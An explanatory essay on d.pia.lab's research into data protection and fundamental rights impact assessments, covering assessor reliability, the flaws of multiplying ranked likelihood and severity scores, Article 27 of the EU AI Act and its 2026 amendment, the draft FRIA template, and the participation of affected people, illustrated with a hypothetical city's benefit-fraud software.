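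The project has shifted somewhat. Its original title called risk "a subjective phenomenon", and it aimed to "debias" the concept. d.pia.lab later announced a seminar series whose title called risk "non-objective" instead. A project description that appears to be newer, also from d.pia.lab, gives three reasons for doubt. It repeats the objection that assessments happen behind closed doors, returns to the conflict between rights and risks raised in 2016, and adds that assessments are too inconsistent to give people legal certainty. Cognitive bias is no longer among the reasons, although psychology remains among the project's methods.

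The newer version seems more defensible. Debiasing an assessor makes sense if there is a correct answer that the bias hides. There may be one for likelihood, in principle, since the city could count its wrongful suspensions. Severity is partly a value judgement, so two unbiased people can still disagree about how bad it is to be wrongly accused of fraud.

### Do assessors agree?

Researchers can test the claim about consistency. In 2026 d.pia.lab launched "Measuring Risks to Rights: A Reliability Study" and invited data protection professionals and experts to take part. The project description lists an inter-rater reliability test, which measures how consistently different professionals assess risk. The laboratory has announced no results so far.

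Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different people give the same rating to the same thing. Simply counting matches exaggerates it, because people who guess will sometimes agree. A common measure for two raters, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two assessors rate the severity of 40 scenarios from 1 to 4 and agree on 22 of them, or 55%. If both use each level equally often, they would agree on about 25% by chance. Kappa is (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.4, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For ordered levels, researchers often use a weighted version that treats ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4.

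Small disagreements between assessors can matter. Even with human review, wrongful suspension scored 2 × 4 = 8, above the city's limit of 6. A second assessor might rate the severity at 3 instead of 4, reasoning that the claimant will get the money back on appeal. The score would then be 2 × 3 = 6, and the city's rule would no longer require consultation, even though the software and the claimants were the same.

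High agreement in the study would not prove that the ratings are right, because professionals with the same training may overlook the same things. Low agreement would be more telling, at least if the participants all had the same information, but it would matter whether they disagreed about likelihood or severity, and whether they ranked the risks in the same order. Assessors who agree on the ranking but not the levels could still help a controller set priorities, though applying a fixed limit to their reports would give different results.

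Recruitment may also affect the results. d.pia.lab invited people to take part and "support Digital Rights in Europe", and offered free tickets and discounts for a summer school on privacy law. That could attract people who take harms to rights more seriously than the average assessor does, and they might agree with each other more than assessors do in practice.

### The trouble with multiplying ranks

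Even if all assessors agreed, the formula would still have a problem, because levels from 1 to 4 are ranks. They put severities in order but do not show that level 4 is twice as bad as level 2. Multiplication makes sense for quantities with real units. For example, a 10% chance of losing 1,000 euros is an expected loss of 100 euros. Humiliation and being afraid to claim have no comparable unit.

A risk with likelihood 2 and severity 2 appears as serious as one with likelihood 4 and severity 1, because multiplying the two numbers gives 4 in both cases. The four levels could instead be numbered 1, 2, 4 and 8. Their order would be the same, and someone who thinks each level is about twice as serious as the one below might well prefer these numbers. The first risk would still score 2 × 2 = 4, but the second would score 8 × 1 = 8, so the tie depends on the numbers chosen for the levels.

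Sometimes a controller can correct for this by moving the limit. Under the new labels, a limit of 8 leads to the same decisions for all sixteen combinations as the city's original limit of 6. But if the original limit had been 4, no new limit would reproduce the city's decisions. The city would have accepted likelihood 4 with severity 1 and rejected likelihood 2 with severity 3, and under the new labels both score 8.

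Some risks can be ranked whatever positive numbers are assigned to the levels, provided the numbers keep the levels in order. One risk is greater than another if it is higher on one scale and no lower on the other. The caseworker's review lowers the likelihood from 3 to 2 and leaves the severity at 4, so it certainly reduces the risk. The city still has to judge whether the reduction is enough, because multiplying the scores does not settle that.

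Controllers can still rate risks. Kloza and his co-authors read the GDPR as suggesting only that an assessment combine likelihood and severity. A controller could instead use a grid and decide whether each of the sixteen combinations of likelihood and severity is acceptable, and why. This would still involve judgement, but readers could see where the controller had exercised it.

### The case for keeping scores

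Wagner and Boiten (2017) write in *Privacy Risk Assessment* that current methods depend heavily on experienced analysts picking the "correct" level on, say, a five-point scale, a complaint the NOR2R researchers would recognise. But Wagner and Boiten conclude that privacy risk needs better measurement. They argue that more scientific metrics would make assessments more accurate and reliable, and so make it easier to build privacy-friendly systems. This argument is more convincing for things that someone can count, such as how often the city's software flags an honest claimant, than for severity.

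Scores also have practical advantages even when they are imprecise. A city with thirty risks and money to deal with only five can use scores to choose among them. If it uses the same scale each year, it can compare this year's assessment with last year's. The EDPB wants controllers to explain what their levels mean, how they rank risks and which risks they accept, and an outsider can check each of those choices. Authorities do look at the quality of these documents. Kloza and his co-authors report that two Belgian airports received fines in 2022 over inadequate DPIAs.

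Describing a risk in words may well be worse than scoring it. An assessor who writes that a risk is "limited" is as open to bias as one who writes 2, and it is harder to tell whether a colleague disagrees. The city's two assessors at least know that they differ by one level of severity, and they can discuss why. The reliability study also depends on ratings that researchers can compare.

This suggests keeping the ratings but defining them more clearly. The laboratory has asked the EDPB for more practical criteria, and in April 2025 it held a seminar on assessing the severity of impacts on fundamental rights, with Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos as speakers. One option is to grade the interference with the right itself, as a court would, as well as the damage that follows. Assessors could consider how much of the right a person can still exercise, how long the interference lasts,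 whether it is reversible and how easily the person can challenge it.

With criteria like these, the city's assessors would have something more definite to argue about than whether the score should be 3 or 4. They could find out how long an appeal takes and whether a claimant can get an emergency payment in the meantime. The EDPB's draft also treats dependency or vulnerability as a factor that can raise a risk. Most benefit claimants depend on the payments the city might stop, which seems a good reason to keep the score at 4 unless the appeal is very quick.

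## Applying the method to AI systems under the EU AI Act

If the city's benefit-fraud software learns from past cases, the city will soon have to carry out another assessment besides the DPIA. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from certain deployers, the organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Members of the laboratory have taken part in the debate over this duty since at least 2023, and much of the detail is still undecided.

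### What Article 27 requires

Article 27(1) of the EU AI Act requires public bodies and private companies that provide public services to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) when they use high-risk AI. The duty also applies to anyone who uses such AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt. A private company that sorts job applications with AI also uses a high-risk system, but it normally does not have to carry out a FRIA.

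Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups the use is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer then sends the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the public body that supervises AI systems on its national market. This rule appears in activeMind.legal's copy of the 2024 text. So an authority should hear about nearly every FRIA, unlike most DPIAs. But the deployer doesn't need the authority's approval and can go ahead without waiting for a reply.

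The six items do not expressly include necessity and proportionality. The city could complete all of them without asking whether random checks would catch as much fraud. It has to address that question in its DPIA, which is a good reason to keep the two assessments together.

Deployers originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include decisions about essential public benefits. Systems on the market by then get a grace period as long as their design stays the same. The 2024 text of the Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for older systems used by public authorities.

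The city cannot avoid the high-risk category by arguing that its software only prepares a decision. Article 6(3) exempts some preparatory tools, but never one that profiles people, as the city's does. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification could still take the software out of the category. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, objected to a suggestion that systems based on linear or logistic regression fall outside Annex III. A fraud score can easily be a logistic regression, so on that reading the city could avoid the FRIA by buying a simpler model, even though a claimant could still lose the rent money. The group also criticised examples implying that human oversight can take a system out of the high-risk category, because caseworkers may trust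 the software without question. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version of the guidelines.

### The academics' letter

In September 2023 the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. Parliament's version included a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Brussels Privacy Hub, a research centre at VUB, feared that the negotiators would weaken it and launched an appeal to keep it. Agenda Digitale (2023) published the letter, dated 12 September, whose first signatories included Gianclaudio Malgieri, Alessandro Mantelero and Mireille Hildebrandt. By 27 September more than 150 academics had signed (ANSA, 2023), including Niels van Dijk.

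d.pia.lab lists four demands, and ANSA quotes a further one, that the duty apply to public and private institutions alike. The enacted law meets them only in part:

| Demand | AI Act |
|---|---|
| Cover public and private users | Public bodies and public services, but otherwise only credit scoring and life and health insurance |
| Clear parameters for the assessment | Six items and an official template, but no scale for rating harm |
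| Disclose the results | Notification of an authority, and a summary in an EU database if the deployer is a public authority |
| Involve affected people, especially vulnerable ones | A recommendation in the recitals |
| Involve independent public authorities | Notification after the assessment, without approval |

Parliament's version of June 2023 would have been more demanding. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, it required detailed plans for reducing harm and an account of the specific risks to marginalised or vulnerable people. The letter cannot have introduced the FRIA, because Parliament had already proposed it. The letter may have helped the duty survive the negotiations, but the duty's survival alone doesn't show that.

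### The laboratory's submission of July 2025

After the law was adopted, debate turned to the official template. The Commission asked for views on the template as part of a wider consultation on high-risk AI, and seven researchers affiliated with the laboratory replied on 18 July 2025. In *Contribution to “targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk”*, Calvi, Casiraghi and colleagues (2025) doubt that likelihood and severity are enough for a FRIA. Rights can conflict, they argue, and a deployer then has to choose between them, however well it has scored the risks. This concern is separate from the worry that assessors cannot measure risks to rights consistently.

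The city would meet this problem as soon as it checked its software for discrimination. To find out whether the software wrongly flags members of an ethnic minority more often than other claimants, it may need to know which claimants belong to that minority, and collecting that information would itself put them at risk. The city could rate undetected discrimination at 8 and misuse of the ethnic data at 6, but it could not decide from those scores whether to collect the data. It would do better to ask, as a court would, whether it could run the test on synthetic or anonymised data and, if not, whether it could limit access and delete the data afterwards.

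The 2026 amendment takes roughly this approach to bias testing. Its new Article 4a allows deployers to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary, other data won't do, and they delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Deployers have no such rule for most other conflicts, so Calvi and colleagues want guidance on necessity and proportionality that draws on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and national constitutional traditions.

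They also ask which rights an assessment should cover. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights is the obvious list, but it has limited effect between private parties and treats environmental protection as a principle, without stating a right to a healthy environment. They suggest borrowing from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI, which also covers democracy and the rule of law.

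The team of assessors should have varied expertise, which for the city would presumably mean a caseworker and a welfare adviser as well as a lawyer and a data scientist. The city would also depend on the supplier, because few deployers can test a complex system themselves. Calvi and colleagues ask how far a deployer may rely on the supplier's documentation. The documented error rate may not apply to the city if, say, the supplier measured it in a richer city where few people claim benefits.

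Their demand that the template "must not be fully automatable" is compatible with Article 27, which requires the Commission's AI Office to provide an automated tool, as long as the tool only helps deployers complete and submit the form. The danger is that software also supplies the answers. A language model could fill every box in a minute with plausible text about claimants' rights without anyone at the city having thought about those rights.

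The submission's proposals on publication mostly seek to clarify an existing duty. Public authorities must already enter summaries of their FRIAs and DPIAs in the EU's database of high-risk systems, but it is unclear how much a summary must contain. Calvi and colleagues propose that each summary include the risks, the measures against them, the reasons why the use is proportionate, the people or bodies involved, and the dates of the last and next reviews. A welfare organisation could use such an entry to challenge the city's reasoning. This would be harder for border control systems, because the AI Act puts their entries in a part of the database that the public can't see.

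### A FRIA built on the DPIA

The most practical proposal is a layered form. A deployer would attach a valid DPIA to cover the right to data protection and, to some extent, the right to private life. The FRIA would then deal with what remains. For the city, the division might look like this:

| Right | Already in the DPIA | Added by the FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Legal basis, data minimisation, deletion | Little, unless the system changes |
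| Private life | Profiling and matching of records | Home visits by inspectors after a flag |
| Non-discrimination | Perhaps one row in the risk table | False alarms compared between groups |
| Social assistance | Perhaps the lost payment, as a risk | How claimants live while a check lasts |
| Good administration and a remedy | Information about automated decisions | Reasons a claimant can understand, and a quick appeal |

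The second column contains "perhaps" because a DPIA should already cover risks to all rights and freedoms, so a thorough one would, in principle, leave little for the FRIA to add. Calvi and colleagues seem to assume that in practice many DPIAs concentrate on data protection, and that a system can comply fully with the GDPR and still harm other rights.

The FRIA can also lead to changes in the DPIA. If the city decides during the FRIA to test for ethnic bias, it starts a new use of sensitive data and has to revise the DPIA. Under the method, both assessments should use compatible scales for likelihood and severity, and deployers should consider cumulative effects. For example, if the city scores housing applications with similar software, the same error in a family's file could lose them both their benefit and their place in the housing queue.

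The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan alternative, combines both assessments in one 64-page document. Its first step is to determine whether each assessment is necessary. Using a single document reduces the chance that two departments describe the same software differently. Layering suits organisations where different people carry out the two assessments, but they would need a way to exchange information without revealing legitimate secrets. The submission also requests this.

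The 2026 amendment made it easier to reuse a DPIA. Under the 2024 wording, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the obligations. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This resembles the laboratory's proposal, but the original Article 27 already linked the two assessments, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the laboratory influenced the amendment.

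The laboratory would let the DPIA stand in for the assessment of only two rights, one of them only partly, while the amendment allows a cross-reference for any right wherever the DPIA already meets an obligation. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomes the survival of the FRIA despite pressure to weaken or remove it, but worries that cross-references could narrow it to data protection. For example, the city might point to a single line in its DPIA that calls discrimination unlikely. Legally that should not be enough, because the line doesn't describe the specific harm to specific groups, but someone at the authority would have to follow the reference to notice the omission.

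### The official template

The European Commission published its draft FRIA template, with an explanatory notice, on 16 November 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, following the structure of Article 27(1). Because the template is still a draft, none of the laboratory's proposals has yet become part of a final version.

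Deployers will have to use the final FRIA template and submit it to the authority, so it will matter more than the EDPB's DPIA template, which is optional. If the FRIA template contains no question about less intrusive alternatives, many deployers will probably not consider them in the FRIA.

The AI Office also invited deployers to express interest, by 4 December 2026, in testing the draft on one of their own systems. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, had asked for "meaningful public consultation" in developing the template. Testing with deployers will show whether a city can complete the form, but is less likely to show whether a claimant would recognise the result. Claimants' organisations would have to raise that in the written consultation.

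Other guidance is already available. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is mainly for public authorities. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) is a note for researchers with EU funding, which the Commission hosts but does not treat as official guidance. Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026) describes the Commission's method, in which assessors rate likelihood and severity for each right on four levels, without numerical scores, and do not average across rights. This avoids the problem of multiplying ranks, and a city could not offset serious discrimination with excellent data security. The city would still have to decide what to do when protecting one right endangers another.

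### Uses that may need a ban

Impact assessment is based on the assumption that a deployer may use a system if it takes enough care. Calvi and colleagues question this assumption for some uses of AI at borders. They cite scholars and campaign groups who consider certain systems oppressive and discriminatory and, in cases such as lie detectors, based on pseudoscience. They ask EU legislators to reconsider their decision to classify such systems as high-risk or make exceptions for them.

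Lie detectors are a good example of the case for a ban. If a machine cannot tell whether a traveller is lying, human oversight and good records won't make it work. It would fail the suitability question in the laboratory's own method, but a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) may not include that question. A ban would remove the need to rely on each border agency to judge its own equipment correctly.

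The submission is more tentative about public services. It argues that efficiency must not override the right to good administration, and that legislators should consider tighter restrictions or bans where the structural risk of error or bias is high. Its example is Finland, where the migration authority introduced automated decisions on permanent residence. Civil society groups, including some that one of the authors works with, objected during the consultation, but the authority went ahead. The submission warns of unjust decisions but doesn't document any, so the case is better evidence that an authority can ignore objections raised in a consultation.

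There is a reasonable argument for the legislators' approach. Applicants also suffer when an office takes a year to answer, and a ban on automation in residence cases would stop tools that quickly approve easy applications as well as tools that wrongly reject people. The high-risk rules allow useful systems but require human oversight and transparency. The argument is much weaker for lie detectors, which have no obvious beneficial use.

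The EU has since extended the list of banned practices through the 2026 amendment, which added AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendment did not add the border or welfare systems that the laboratory had mentioned, but the AI Act provides for regular reviews of the list.

### Who takes part in the assessment

Alessandra Calvi, a doctoral researcher at the laboratory, has studied the people whom assessments tend to miss. Since October 2021, Calvi has had a research mandate on a project that reinterprets the DPIA "through intersectional gender lenses" to make smart cities more inclusive. Paul De Hert and the computer scientist Dimitris Kotzinos supervise it, according to CPDP's *Reclaiming Algorithm Impact Assessments*. An intersectional analysis considers how characteristics such as gender, race, disability and social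 status combine. The 2025 submission proposes that the FRIA template require such an analysis.

Some invented figures for the fraud software show what such an analysis can find. Suppose each of these groups contains 1,000 honest claimants:

| Group | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Women born in the country | 20 |
| Women born abroad | 80 |
| Men born in the country | 80 |
| Men born abroad | 20 |

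The software wrongly flags 100 of the 2,000 women, or 5%, and 5% of the men. The rate is also 5% both for people born in the country and for those born abroad. If the city checks gender and birthplace separately, it finds no difference. But a woman born abroad is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a woman born in the country.

The city can't simply check every combination of characteristics. Five characteristics with two values each make 32 groups. With 4,000 honest claimants, each group would average 125 people and about six false alarms, so chance alone would produce large differences between groups. Someone has to choose which combinations to examine, and people who have dealt with the benefits office may have a better idea than the supplier.

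Calvi, Anastasia Karagianni and Maciej Otmianowski ran a workshop on such participation at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference on 21 May 2025. They wanted to turn algorithmic impact assessment, the general practice of assessing in advance how an algorithm may affect people, from an exercise for experts into a collective one. d.pia.lab says this would arguably lead to fairer AI systems, but warns of "participation washing", because people can take part without having a share in the decision. For example, the city could invite twenty claimants to a meeting, change nothing and then say it developed the software with the community.

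In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2025), Kaminski and Malgieri find a similar weakness in the law. Many rules on participation are soft or vague, partly because their supporters want different things. Some want communities to have power over technology, while others see consultation as a way for an organisation to manage its risks. Kaminski and Malgieri consider participation necessary but not sufficient, and propose that affected groups also get a right to contest AI systems collectively. Under such a right, the twenty claimants could challenge the software after the city had ignored them.

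Data & Society, a US research institute, has tried participatory assessment. Its *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports three pilots: one with the city of San José, one on support for victims of gender-based violence in South Africa, and one with a wellness company in San Francisco. The researchers asked people whom the systems might affect about likely harms. Participants raised the criminalisation of homelessness, the retraumatisation of survivors and dependency on wellness chatbots. They did not need technical expertise to identify these harms, and they often questioned whether automation suited the problem at all.

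This gives limited support to the laboratory's view that affected people notice things experts overlook. Data & Society says technical audits alone would have missed these risks, but its summary describes no parallel expert audit for comparison. The three pilots were also run by the people developing the method, so they can't show how well it would work in an ordinary benefits office.

The pilots offer less support for the hope that participation leads to fairer systems. The summary lists what participants found, but does not report that any of the three organisations changed or dropped its system as a result. Data & Society concludes that findings have influence when there is outside pressure, such as press coverage or a legal mandate, and that the exercise can become merely symbolic without a commitment to act. This is close to the workshop's warning, and it suggests that the city should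 tell claimants, before consulting them, which decisions they can still change.

Participation also does not seem to happen by itself, and a recommendation in a recital is unlikely to change that. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) reports pilot FRIAs with little or no participation by affected groups, a limited understanding of fundamental rights, and a tendency, especially among companies, to define the scope narrowly.

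### Duplicated duties and cost

Every extra meeting and test costs money, and the city already has to produce a DPIA. The EU gave cost as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In the amendment's recitals, it said that late technical standards and late national supervision had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. This argument concerns the high-risk rules in general, and the recitals give no separate figure for the FRIA. But a small town with one data protection officer could fairly ask why it should describe the same software to two authorities on two forms.

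The laboratory proposes sharing work between the two assessments. Besides the layered form and compatible scales, it suggests that one round of consultation could serve both if the organisers ask the right questions.

That deals with duplication better than with cost. The city would save time by not describing its data again, but it would have new expenses for comparing false alarms between groups, paying claimants for their time, assembling a more varied team and carrying out regular reviews. FRA (2025), whose interviews finished before the Commission proposed the amendment, welcomed simpler regulation as long as it does not come "at the expense of fundamental rights". By that standard, the city could drop the second description of its database without harming claimants, but it should keep the test for false alarms, since the DPIA may never have included one.
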